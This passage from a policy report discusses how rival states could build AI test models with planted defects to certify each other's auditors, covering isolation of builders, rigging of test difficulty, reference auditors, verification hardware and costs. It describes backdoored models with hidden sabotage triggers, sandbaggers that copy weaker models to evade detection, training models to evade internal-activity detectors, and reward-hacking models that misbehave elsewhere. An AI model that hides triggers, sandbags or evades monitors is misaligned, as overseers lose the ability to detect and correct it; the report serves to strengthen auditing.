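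Finding people who can work together may be easier. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. University researchers might be a better choice for a joint team than government engineers because they have fewer secrets to protect.

### A team that knows every answer

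The OPCW keeps the people who prepare its tests separate from the candidates who take them. A joint team cannot easily do this, because engineers from both states would know every defect in every model, so each government would have people who could tip off its auditors.

A state has some reason not to leak the answers to its own auditors. Auditors who pass only because they knew the answers may miss defects in the rival's real models, which would hurt the state that sent them. But officials may want good scores for their own sake, as KPMG's staff did. A government may also care more about getting inspectors into its rival's companies than about how well they audit. If it suspects the other side of leaking, it has a further motive to leak, since otherwise its auditors might be the only ones to fail. If both sides leaked, both sets of auditors would pass and neither government would complain,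 which is the kind of collusion third states fear.

### Isolating the team

One remedy is to cut the team off from the outside world until the auditors have submitted their reports. China already isolates the people who write its university entrance exam until students have taken it.

Test models take longer to make than exam questions. If construction took six months and the audit another month, engineers who knew the answers from the start would be out of contact for seven months, and few good ones would volunteer. The team could shorten the isolation by preparing in the open. It would first write its software, collect training examples for several hundred possible defects, and practise on models that it would not use in the test. It would then go into isolation to choose the defects and to train and check the real models. With good preparation, this last stage might take a few weeks.

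The choice of defects should be random. Otherwise engineers could agree on a code with their auditors before going in, such as proposing only river names as triggers, and isolation would not prevent this. Suppose the team has prepared 500 triggers, numbered 0 to 499. Each side secretly picks a number in that range and commits to it in the same way as to an answer key. They then reveal the numbers, add them and take the remainder after division by 500. If one side picked 317 and the other 402, the sum is 719 and the team uses trigger 219. Neither side can steer the result if the other chose its number at random.

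Isolation has to be very strict because a useful message can be very short. If 10 of 20 models are defective, there are 184,756 possible sets of ten, so 18 yes-or-no signals are enough to identify the right set. An engineer could hide that many in the wording of a letter home. Renumbering the models after the team has finished makes such a message useless. Auditors also get no credit for naming a defective model unless they demonstrate the defect. A message describing the defects would still be useful, but it would be longer and harder to hide.

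When the engineers go home, they take their knowledge of the team's methods with them. Both governments would learn about the same amount, so neither would gain an advantage over the other in later tests. Auditors from third countries would be at a disadvantage compared with both.

### Splitting the work

The other remedy is for each side to plant defects in its own set of models without showing the other side, and for a referee to draw models from both sets. The two sides would still agree on the base model, the training software, the number of examples and the acceptance rules, but American and Chinese engineers would work in separate parts of the site.

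As the calculation for a common pool showed, the referee would have to exclude models built by an auditor's own side from that auditor's score. If each side's auditors need 30 defective and 30 clean models, a split team therefore has to build 120, while a fully joint team can build 60 and use them for everybody.

Splitting also loses the main benefit of a joint team, because no engineer from the auditors' own side has seen the models that count towards their score. The two sides could recover some of this benefit if each deposited its training examples and settings with the referee before the test. Once the reports were in, the other side could read the deposited material for a disputed control and repeat the training to see whether it produced much the same model. This would reveal each side's methods, though later than in a fully joint team.

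Cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data, according to the Chinese scholar Dong in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. In principle, a side could use it to prove that it had started from the agreed base model and used exactly 6,000 examples. It would be much harder to prove that the examples were harmless, since that depends on what they mean.

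Splitting every defect, so that one side chooses the behaviour and the other the trigger, would give each side's auditors half of every answer. An auditor who knows the trigger can try it and see what the model does.

Split construction is therefore close to having each state build the test for the other's auditors. The difference is that both states use the same base model, software and rules, which makes the two sets of test models easier to compare but does not guarantee that they are equally hard.

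### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union once carried out a comparably sensitive technical project. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but a dispute over how to verify the limit delayed its ratification for more than a decade. The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX, a method that measures how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the explosion, while the Soviet government preferred to record seismic waves from a distance.

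In December 1987 the two governments agreed to test the measurements on real explosions. Each could measure one or two blasts of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. American and Soviet scientists measured the first of two blasts in Nevada on 17 August 1988, to help their governments agree on verification measures for the treaty, according to a US statement in the Reagan Library (1988). The second followed four weeks later at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. In a statement that day, also in the Reagan Library (1988), the US government said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and not intrusive, and that Moscow should now be able to accept its routine use.

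The US government was praising its own preferred method on the day of the test, so its praise is weak evidence of how well the method worked. The treaty's ratification in 1990 is better evidence that the exercise was useful. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* attributes the ratification to confidence-building steps that the scientists developed at the two sites. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought getting to know the American physicists had mattered more than the measuring procedures.

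Nobody was sitting a test in the experiment, so there were no candidates to tip off. Its closest AI equivalent would be an open practice exercise. A joint team would build the models and give both governments the answer key, and auditors from both countries would try their methods on the same models. They could find out which methods work and whether they agree on what counts as demonstrating a defect. A leak would do no harm, since the exercise would not certify anyone. The Soviet-American experiment took about nine months from the December agreement to the second explosion, so a practice exercise might be possible well before a certification scheme.

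### Equipment that both sides must trust

The next precedent deals with equipment. An inspector can check whether a container holds a nuclear warhead by measuring the radiation coming from it, but a detailed measurement may reveal how the warhead works. Britain and Norway began working on this problem in 2007. Although they are allies, Britain had to keep warhead designs secret from Norway, because Norway has no nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire any.

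British and Norwegian scientists designed an "information barrier", a device that takes the full measurement of a warhead, compares it with agreed criteria and displays only a red or green light. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and Britons playing inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead. They produced working prototypes but did not fully solve the problem of how an inspector can trust a device that the host has had in its possession.

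The host must know that the device leaks no secrets, and the inspector must know that its light is correct, so each would like to be the last to handle it. Designing it together helps both sides understand what it should do, but they still have to check that a particular device matches the design.

Random selection can help deter either side from secretly altering a device. Suppose the two sides make ten devices, draw one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If one side has secretly altered a single device, there is only a 10% chance that it is drawn for use, and a 90% chance that the other side takes it apart and may discover the alteration. Altering all ten would ensure that an altered device is used, but would make discovery far more likely.

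An AI test has the same conflict. The builders and auditors must know that the equipment does not copy the models' weights or the auditors' tools. The auditors must also know that the answers come unfiltered from the test model that both sides signed.

### A data centre under joint control

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "neutral mutually verified data center" for checking whether states comply with AI agreements. The parties would build and secure it together, perhaps in a country not strongly aligned with either. Normally nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. After inspecting the hardware, they would install cameras and other sensors to detect tampering without showing what the chips are computing. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy all the computers' memory if it feared an attack.

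A joint team could build and test its models in such a centre. Harack and colleagues also describe encrypting a model with two keys, one held by each side, so that neither can read it alone. This would prevent either government from taking a test model home to study before the test, but the engineers would still remember what they had planted.

One of their principles is that both sides should be able to verify the infrastructure, but at least some of the data used to judge compliance must stay secret. A fully joint team shares the answers as well as the computers. Split construction fits the principle better because the two sides share the computers and software while each keeps its own planted defects private.

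Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start immediately, but they acknowledge that some security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They think no civilian AI data centre today could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. Disconnecting the centre from outside networks would help, but they caution that blocking every possible radio or acoustic signal is much harder than it sounds.

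In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, researchers from China and several Western countries have since discussed what it would take to advance "mutually trusted R&D" on verification (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They describe three complementary ways to check a commitment, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They stress that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will require more research and testing, involving public authorities and industry. The paper shows that experts from both countries can agree on a text about the problem, though writing a paper together reveals far less than building models together.

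### Would either side trust jointly made hardware?

Neither government is likely to rely on an advanced chip that its rival helped make, because a hidden circuit could leak the answer key or change a test model's answers. Harack and colleagues write that nobody can check the entire structure of a leading AI chip without destroying it, and that chipmakers guard their designs and production closely. Taking apart nine out of ten chips would therefore be a much less convincing check than taking apart nine out of ten simple radiation detectors.

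However, the two sides may not need to make any AI chips together. Harack and colleagues suggest placing verification devices elsewhere, for example in the network equipment that connects the computers. Such devices can be simple enough for both sides to make together in older factories. The researchers estimate that the two sides could design, build and install them with as little as several months of focused work.

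Each side could install its own device to record a fingerprint of the same traffic, so the two sides would not have to trust the same one. A mismatch would show that at least one device was faulty or rigged, and a third device from a credible outsider would help to show which. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that uses network taps to capture a data centre's traffic for later checking.

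A joint team could apply the same idea to the AI chips by running each test model on two sets of computers, one supplied by each state, and comparing the results. Different chips round numbers differently, so the team would have to allow for small differences in the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. Larger differences would reveal that one set of computers was running a different model or that its answers had been altered. The comparison would not reveal whether a computer had been set up to record the answer key, because recording it doesn't change the model's answers. To prevent that kind of leak, the parties would have to rely on guards, inspections and keeping the computers free of any outside connection.

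These precautions would need to work for only a limited time. If a joint team starts from an open-weight model and publishes the test models and answer key afterwards, most of what the computers hold is secret only until the test ends. By contrast, a data centre that checks treaty compliance may have to protect military and commercial secrets for many years.

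## Each state building the tests for the other's auditors

Rival states that will not share a team or a data centre could still test each other's auditors by exchanging models. One round between states A and B might go as follows.

1. The two governments agree on the kinds of defect, the number of models, the auditors' access and a pass mark for each type of error.
2. State B builds its test models at home, with its own engineers and computers, and deposits the answer key with a referee from a third country.
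3. State A's auditors examine the models and send their reports to the referee.
4. The referee scores the reports and announces whether the auditors have passed.
5. The roles reverse. State A builds the models, and B's auditors examine them.

Both states should hand over their models on the same day. Otherwise, the state that goes second could make its test harder after seeing how its own auditors did.

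The main advantage is that nobody who knows the answers wants to help the candidates. The leaks at KPMG and Y-12 came through people who worked with the candidates or hoped to. A would need a spy or a hacker inside B's programme for its auditors to learn B's answer key.

A base model is also easier to find, because B can start from one of its own companies' models without giving the weights to a secretariat or to a rival's engineers. A's auditors would see that model in the test, but under the agreement they would examine models like it anyway.

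B also has good reason to build the clean controls carefully, because a false alarm about a real model would hurt its own companies. It will want the controls to have the same harmless oddities as its real models. If A's auditors call these controls dangerous, B can show third states that A's accusations are unreliable.

The closest precedent is the 2015 iCTF, a hacking contest for universities in which every team had to write a piece of software with a security hole for the other teams to attack. No team could score by attacking its own software. There were 35 teams and 35 such programs, according to *iCTF*, UC Santa Barbara's history of the contest. Teams were tempted to make their holes very hard to find, so the organisers ranked the programs by how many teams broke in, and penalised a team if too few or too many did, according to the rules on CTFtime (2015).

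That rule works because dozens of teams attack each program. In an exchange between two states, only one side's auditors attack each set of models, and those auditors could do badly on purpose to get the builder penalised.

### What a cheating builder wants

No published study appears to examine states building tests for each other's auditors, so the following account of the builder's incentives is based on reasoning, not evidence. It assumes, as work on verification commonly does, that a state may try to cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that some parties may see a strategic benefit in breaking an AI agreement, and they plan for well-resourced states trying to evade verification.

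If B intends to hide a dangerous model, it will want A's auditors to be incompetent or absent, and it can use the test to bring about either.

- If the test is too easy, weak auditors get certificates and later clear the hidden model. A is pleased with the result and does not complain.
- If the test is too hard, good and bad auditors all fail, and nobody from A examines B's models.
- If the test is unlike B's real models, auditors can pass it on merit and still be unprepared. A state that is hiding a model's hacking skill might plant nothing but political bias.

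B's choice between an easy test and a hard one depends on what happens when no auditor qualifies. If B can release its models unexamined, it benefits from a hard test. If the agreement treats unexamined models as violations, failing every auditor would hurt B, so an easy test becomes more attractive. Negotiators should therefore settle that rule before they discuss the test.

A state that intends to comply, by contrast, wants A's auditors to be competent, because A will believe them when they clear the state's models. But it may still prefer a harsh test if it dislikes having foreigners inside its companies.

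How hard the builder tries can greatly affect how well the auditors do. In the sandbagging experiment, the auditors did far better in the trial game, when the builders made only a token effort, than in the final game.

### How difficulty decides who passes

Suppose two teams want a certificate, which requires finding 80% of the planted defects. The detection rates below are invented. The last two columns give each team's chance of finding at least 24 defects in 30 defective models, assuming that each model is an independent trial.

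| Test | Strong team finds | Weak team finds | Strong team passes | Weak team passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 85% | over 99% | 85% |
| Medium | 85% | 50% | 85% | under 0.1% |
| Hard | 40% | 10% | almost never | almost never |

Only the medium test separates the two teams. The weak team on the easy test and the strong team on the medium test both find 85% of the defects, so a government that does not know how hard the test was cannot tell from a score of 85% whether a team is weak or strong.

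B can exclude the strong team without making the whole test hard. If it replaces four of the 30 medium defects with hard ones, the team's expected score is

(26 × 0.85 + 4 × 0.40) / 30 = 79%,

and its chance of passing falls from 85% to 55%. With eight hard defects, the chance is 23%. Helping the weak team through takes much more rigging, because 26 of the 30 defects would have to be easy before its expected score reached 80%.

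A would struggle to prove that B had slipped in four hard defects, since results also vary in tests that nobody has rigged. In one chemical weapons test, 16 of the 27 regular participants got the top grade, according to the OPCW (2024). In another, the OPCW (2025) gave it to only 7 of 24. Different laboratories may have taken part, which could explain some of the gap, but A would face the same uncertainty when comparing rounds.

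### Whether retaliation keeps a builder honest

If B rigs the test it builds for A's auditors, A can rig the next test it builds for B's. Whether this threat deters B depends on how much B wants its own auditors inside A's companies.

Let *v* be the value to B, in each round, of having its auditors certified, and *c* the cost to B of having A's certified auditors examine its models. If both states build fairly, B gains *v* − *c* every round. If B rigs a test and A builds fairly, B gains *v* in that round. After that A rigs its tests too, no auditors qualify on either side, and B gains nothing. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that B gives to each round relative to the one before. Building fairly for ever is worth (*v* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*), and rigging is worth *v*, so B does at least as well by building fairly when

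*c* ≤ *δv*.

With *v* = 10 and *δ* = 0.9, B builds fairly as long as it loses no more than 9 from inspections. A state protecting ordinary trade secrets may well be below that limit. A state hiding a dangerous model is probably far above it, because it could lose more from discovery than its own auditors will ever gain. Retaliation therefore restrains states that were likely to comply anyway, but does little to deter a state hiding a dangerous model, which is the main concern.

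The calculation also assumes that A notices the rigging. If a test is too hard, A may conclude that its auditors are weak, and if it is too easy, A sees only that they passed. Two governments could start routinely certifying each other's weak teams without ever discussing it, and third states could not tell from the pass rates.

### What the builder learns about the auditors

Suppose B hides 30 defects, six with each of five training methods. A's auditors find all six for three of the methods, five for the fourth and one for the fifth. They have found 24 defects and passed. B now knows to use the fifth method if it ever wants to hide a real defect.

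Taylor and colleagues describe something similar on a small scale. Their red team concluded, partly from the results of the trial game, that a sandbagger is harder to catch if it learns to copy a weaker model's answers than if it learns from a model told to do badly. Both sandbaggers in the final game copied a weaker model.

If the test models run on B's computers, B may learn even more. Its engineers could read every question the auditors ask, work out which tools they rely on, and see where they give up.

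A's auditors would therefore have reason to hold back their best methods, at least when they can pass without them and when a method stops working once the other side knows about it. Detectors that read a model's internal activity are an example, since earlier research had shown that a developer can train a model to evade them. Taylor and colleagues barred their red team from doing so. Two states could adopt that rule for test models, but neither could enforce it on models the other keeps secret.

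Holding a method back has some advantages. The certificate then shows the least that A's auditors can do, and B cannot be sure what else they might detect in a real audit. If the auditors find a defect with the secret method, they can often prove it by showing a prompt that triggers the behaviour, without explaining how they found the prompt. But a team that doesn't use its best tools is more likely to fail the test. A certificate that names particular tools would also not cover the secret method, so the demonstration would be the only evidence for any finding made with it.

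### What the auditors learn about the builder

Auditors who take the test learn how B hides defects, especially if the organiser publishes the answer key afterwards. B will therefore leave its best concealment methods out of the test. Auditors could pass a test that was fair by every agreed measure without having seen the methods B would use if it cheated.

Some of this exposure would do good. Sheehan argues that if a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, its inventors would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. If B's engineers learn from A's auditors how to detect sabotage, they can look for it in their own models. But a government can use the same knowledge to hide sabotage.

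Testing for dangerous abilities is riskier because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, a good way to measure such an ability could guide a state that was trying to develop it. They suggest that rivals work together on less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. Two states could safely begin with test models that have these defects, but finding them would be weak evidence that auditors could also find a concealed hacking ability.

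### When exposure keeps states away

The state with the better detection methods has more to lose from an exchange, and it may refuse to take part unless it badly wants access to the other's models. The Soviet Union had a similar worry about CORRTEX, the American cable method for measuring nuclear explosions. According to the Los Angeles Times, it objected at first that the close access CORRTEX required to its test site might let the Americans spy on nuclear secrets.

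It dropped the objection for the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which exposed both sides equally because each team brought its own equipment to both test sites, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets to Hold Joint Nuclear Tests* (1987) had reported an American official's description of the purpose as calibrating the equipment. The two countries also agreed to exchange data under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, ratified in 1990, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) calls their first agreement to share data on their nuclear testing programmes.

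This suggests that rivals will accept a good deal of exposure if it is mutual and they want the agreement. But the two teams in 1988 could compare independent measurements of the same explosion. In a reciprocal AI test, the builder sets the right answer, and the auditors cannot check it until the test is over.

The Open Skies Treaty limited exposure in another way. Bucknall and colleagues explain that its members could fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a set resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others could see. A and B could similarly agree on a list of auditing tools that both are willing to reveal, and allow only those in the test. The certificates would then cover only tools that the builder already knew about.

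### Reference auditors

The best protection against rigged difficulty is to try the models on reference auditors, who are people or AI agents of known skill and are not candidates. If they do much better or worse on B's models than on A's, the referee can reject some of B's before the scores count.

A weak reference team is as useful as a strong one because it should fail a fair test. The weak team in the example would pass an easy test of 30 defects 85% of the time and a medium one almost never, so a single pass would be a clear warning that the test is too easy. A single failure by the strong team would be weaker evidence of an unfair test, since that team would fail a fair medium test 15% of the time.

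To catch four hard defects among 30, the referee has to check each model separately. Suppose ten strong reference auditors independently examine every defective model, and the referee accepts a model only if at least seven of them find the defect. If each auditor has an 85% chance of finding a medium defect and a 40% chance of finding a hard one, this check would remove about 95% of the hard defects and wrongly reject about 5% of the medium ones.

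It would also take 300 examinations for each side's defective models, far too many for human teams. AI agents are more practical because they can examine every model many times, as AuditBench's agent did. But runs of the same agent are not independent, because they share its blind spots, so the referee should use several different agents.

Measuring the reference auditors' skill would require testing them on other models with planted defects, and someone would have to build those too. But the referee can compare A's models with B's without an exact measure of that skill, by checking whether the same reference auditors find both sets about equally hard.

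A builder might still make models that are hard only for its rival's auditors. Suppose A's auditors rely on tools that read a model's internal activity, while the reference auditors mostly ask questions. B could plant defects that show up under questioning but are difficult to see in internal activity. The reference results would look normal, and A's auditors would fail. The referee should therefore use reference auditors with a wide range of tools, and choose them at random after both states have handed over their models. The reference auditors would have to avoid contact with the candidates until the reports were in.

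If the two states use reference auditors, they could also borrow the hacking contest's penalty for setting problems at the wrong difficulty. The referee would base the penalty on the reference auditors' results, so that candidates could not trigger it by failing on purpose. The penalty might be to suspend the certificates of the builder's own auditors until the builder delivers an acceptable set of test models. As argued earlier, this would still not deter a state that cares more about hiding a model than about inspecting its rival's models.

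### Checking that the defects are real

A third party should also follow the instructions in the answer key and confirm that each defect appears. Otherwise B could fail A's auditors for missing defects that the test models don't have.

A test model can have a real defect and still be an unfair test. Suppose B trains a model to sabotage code only when a certain eight-digit number appears in the request. The checker types the number, sees the sabotage and approves the model. An auditor who tried a million numbers at random would have a 1% chance of finding it. The rules should therefore require triggers that could plausibly come up when people use the model, such as a topic, a type of customer or a date.

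A should choose the categories of defect and B should choose the details, so that B cannot test only for faults that its real models do not have. Each side would ask for the defects it most fears in the other's models. This works only for faults that A can name and that somebody knows how to plant and recognise. Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of evaluations is still young, and that many important properties of AI systems may be impossible to verify for now.

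It also helps if each state builds the same number of models by the same deadline, for example 30 defective and 30 clean. This avoids an argument between the governments about who is doing more work. But it does not make the tests equally hard, since B can fill its quota of 30 defective models with 26 medium defects and four hard ones.

### Telling the builder only pass or fail

The referee could tell B only whether A's auditors had passed. In the example with five training methods, B would then not learn that the fifth had worked. But B could still find out whether a method worked by using it alone for a whole test and seeing whether the auditors failed. To prevent this, every test should have to include several methods, with a limit on the share of each.

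This protection is of little use if B can watch the audit. The referee would have to run the models on its own machines, but the company that owns the base model may not want the weights to leave its premises. Scher and Thiergart describe secure areas inside chips that would run only code both parties had approved, without showing either party the other's sensitive data. They add that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. A's auditors might also have to show B their tools' code to get it approved, which would reveal much of what they were trying to protect.

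Keeping the detailed results secret also makes the scoring harder to check. If B hears only that A's auditors passed, it cannot tell whether the referee accepted vague reports. A small appeals panel from third countries could read the reports on B's behalf. The organiser could publish the full results years later, when the tools are out of date and a builder would gain little from knowing what they missed.

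### Dividing the clean models from the defective ones

Another way to use the two states' interests is to have each build the kind of model it cares about. B fears false alarms, so it would build the clean controls for A's auditors. A fears misses, so A or a third party would build the defective models. B then couldn't fail A's auditors by making the defects too hard to find, and A or the third party would be responsible if the defects were too easy.

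If A builds the defective models, however, its auditors may again have friends among the builders. A might leak the answers to get its auditors certified, as it could in a joint team. A third party would be safer, but the two states would then need to set up and pay something like a secretariat, though it would build only half the models.

A worse weakness of the division, whoever builds the defective half, is that auditors may be able to tell whether a model is clean from who made it. The two builders will have different habits, and possibly different base models. If A's auditors can tell the builders apart, they would still have to find and demonstrate the defects in the defective half, so their misses would count as before. But they could avoid every false alarm by clearing everything B built, which would defeat the purpose of having B build the controls.

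Having both builders make some clean and some defective models reduces the problem. In a set of 60, B might build 20 clean models and 10 defective ones, while a third party builds 10 clean and 20 defective. An auditor who recognises B's work then knows only that the model has a one in three chance of being defective. Someone who guessed from the builder alone would classify 40 of the 60 correctly, compared with about 30 by tossing a coin. But B would again be building defective models for its rival's auditors, so those ten would need to go through the reference auditors and the independent checks like any others.

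## What the models cost and who would pay

Auditors who have seen a test model can describe it to their colleagues, so an organiser needs new models for every round. The cost of a round is

*C* = *B* + (*N* + *U*)(*d* + *t* + *v*) + *H* + *R*.

*B* is the cost of access to a base model, and *N* is the number of test models, including a reserve. *U* is the number of replacements for models that fail their checks or that the referee uses up in a retest. Each model costs *d* for training data, *t* for training and *v* for validation, which means checking that the defect works and that nothing else reveals it. *H* covers secure hosting, including the computers the auditors work on, and *R* covers the referee.

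The examples below assume 80 test models: 30 defective, 30 clean and 20 in reserve. Kane and colleagues found a pass rate of seven in 13 for the smaller AuditBench models. At that rate, a builder would have to make about 150 models to end up with 80, so *U* could be almost as large as *N*.

### Fine-tuning a model

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or part of a word. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time. Suppose the base model has 49 billion active parameters and the builder trains it on 40 million tokens, which is what AuditBench's 40,000 documents would come to at 1,000 tokens each. The training then takes

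6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

An Nvidia H100, a widely rented AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum. It would need a little over eight hours.

Most providers charge between $2 and $7 an hour for an H100, and one widely cited median is $3.39, according to Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026). Narahari writes for Akash, which rents out these chips, but IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) gives a similar range, from $1.49 to $6.98. At the median price, eight hours cost about $27. The method that Sheshadri and colleagues used should cost less, because they froze the original parameters and trained a small set of added ones (a LoRA adapter), which saves up to a third of the operations.

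One chip cannot hold a model of this kind, however. If the model has a trillion parameters in total, at two bytes each, its weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 25 chips. A builder who rented 64 chips for a day per model, to allow for loading, failed starts and quick checks, would pay about $5,200 per model and about $420,000 for all 80.

Prices can also change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents as demand for AI services jumped. The cheapest offers would not suit a secret test, because the builder has to trust whoever owns the machines. Amazon charges $5.97 an hour for H100s reserved in advance, and training the 80 models at that price would cost about $730,000.

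### Defects from longer training

Fine-tuning a model on examples of a defect produces the defect artificially. Auditors may be more interested in defects that arise during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. A model that learns to cheat on the tasks may also start to misbehave elsewhere, as happened with the models that Golechha, Black and Bloom trained.

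Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to write all its attempts before it can learn from them. No published price for such a test model is known, so this estimate uses assumed quantities. Suppose the same base model makes 500,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, or 5 billion tokens in total. Learning from them takes about 1,000 chip-hours. Writing them takes only a third as many operations, but chips usually write much less efficiently than they train. If they run at a tenth of their training speed, writing takes another 3,400 chip-hours. Renting the chips would then cost about $15,000 per model, or $150,000 if the tasks are long pieces of software work that need 100,000 tokens per attempt.

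Clean controls need comparable training, so 80 models would cost between $1.2 million and $12 million. The builder must also design the tasks and then find out what the model has learned. Fine-tuning starts from a description of the defect, but with reinforcement learning the builder may have to audit the model before writing the answer key.

Training a defective model from scratch costs far more. The table compares the costs of the three methods at $3.39 an hour. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated the operation counts for whole models and marks its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

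| How the defect gets into the model | Operations | Chip-hours | Rent for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 40 million tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8 | $28 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500,000 short attempts | 2 × 10²¹ | 4,400 | $15,000 |
| From scratch, on the scale of DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 million | $10 million |
| From scratch, on the scale of GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 46 million | $155 million |
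| From scratch, on the scale of Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $1.2 billion |

Even at $2 an hour, a single model on the scale of Grok 4 would cost about $700 million in rent for one successful training run, excluding data, staff and failed attempts. No plausible testing budget covers dozens of such models, so a builder who wanted a frontier model with a defect from its original training would have to find an existing one. A company might lend a model that its own training had spoiled. The company would already have paid for the training, but nobody could be sure that the answer key listed all of the model's defects.

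Computing makes up most of the cost of training a model from scratch. It adds little to the cost of fine-tuning one, where the money goes on people, checks and the site. With reinforcement learning, computing is a minor cost if the attempts are short and possibly a major one if they are long.

### Staff, checks and the audit itself

Writing the training data can cost more than the training itself. If another model writes the 40 million tokens at an assumed $15 per million, the data costs $600 per test model.

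Automated validation is also fairly cheap. Auditing 80 models as thoroughly as AuditBench's agent did, with 208 runs per model at 25,000 tokens each, would take 416 million tokens and cost about $21,000 at an assumed $50 per million. Reading the test models' answers would cost extra, perhaps several times that amount. The Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that widening an evaluation adds sources of variance to the result, so models that use software or work with other models will need more runs.

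People cost much more. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits, set out to raise $13 million for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The sum was for two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. That comes to about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. At this rate, an office with 25 builders and checkers and 12 people working for the referee would need about $17 million a year.

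It might also struggle to fill the posts. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, employs fewer than 50 people full time, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

The other large cost is computers for the auditors. A separate copy of a trillion-parameter model needs about 32 chips to run comfortably. A team that runs ten models continuously for four weeks uses 215,000 chip-hours, which cost $730,000 at the median price, more than the generous allowance for training all 80 models. The organiser could use fewer chips by loading the base model once and adding each test model's adapter when an auditor asks for it. But auditors with access to the weights could then see exactly what the builder had changed, even if the base model was secret.

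Together these estimates suggest a budget of about $30 million for a year with one round and four teams of auditors. The staff numbers and the sums for the site, the base model and the replacements are guesses.

| Item | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| 25 builders and checkers | $11.6 million |
| 12 people for the referee | $5.6 million |
| Renting chips to train 80 fine-tuned models | $0.4 million |
| Computers for four teams of auditors | $2.9 million |
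| Secure site and guards | $6.0 million |
| Base model and replacements | $3.5 million |

Staff account for 57% of this cost and training for 1.4%, so the choice of builder affects the cost mainly by changing how many people are needed. Reciprocal testing needs two teams of builders and two sets of models. A joint team makes only one set, but it may need almost as many people as two teams if its engineers always work in mixed pairs. Either arrangement could add as much as $12 million to the total, although states that already employ such engineers would notice the increase less.

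### How far open-weight models lag

A builder can avoid most of the cost of a base model by using an open-weight one, but the test model will then be weaker than the models the auditors will examine. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The four-month figure may therefore understate the difference.

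Estimates of the lag for particular skills are mostly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, and at about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly in September. AISI, the British institute, found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model from February on short hacking tasks and one from the previous November on longer exercises. That puts it four to seven months behind, compared with AISI's earlier estimate of six to ten months. CAISI, the American centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

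The true lag could be longer if developers tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that the private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often run open-weight models through outside providers, whose versions can perform worse than the original.

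Hacking is among the abilities governments most want auditors to find, so the estimates of four to seven months are probably more relevant than the general average. They also make it harder to divide the test fairly between American and Chinese base models. In Epoch AI's May table, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, while OpenAI's older open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8. Newer American releases may have narrowed that gap, but the organiser would have to check before building half the test on each country's models.

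Test models also become outdated while people build and use them. Suppose the builder picks an open-weight base that is four to seven months behind the frontier, takes six months to make and check the test models, and the certificates last a year. If progress continues at a steady pace, by the time the certificates expire auditors will be examining models 22 to 25 months ahead of those on which they qualified. A company that donated its newest model would cut this gap to 18 months. Halving the life of the certificate would cut the gap by six months, about as much as a frontier base model would, without requiring any company's consent. But it would mean holding two rounds a year, with new models and another $3 million of computing for the audits each time.

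### When the tested party pays

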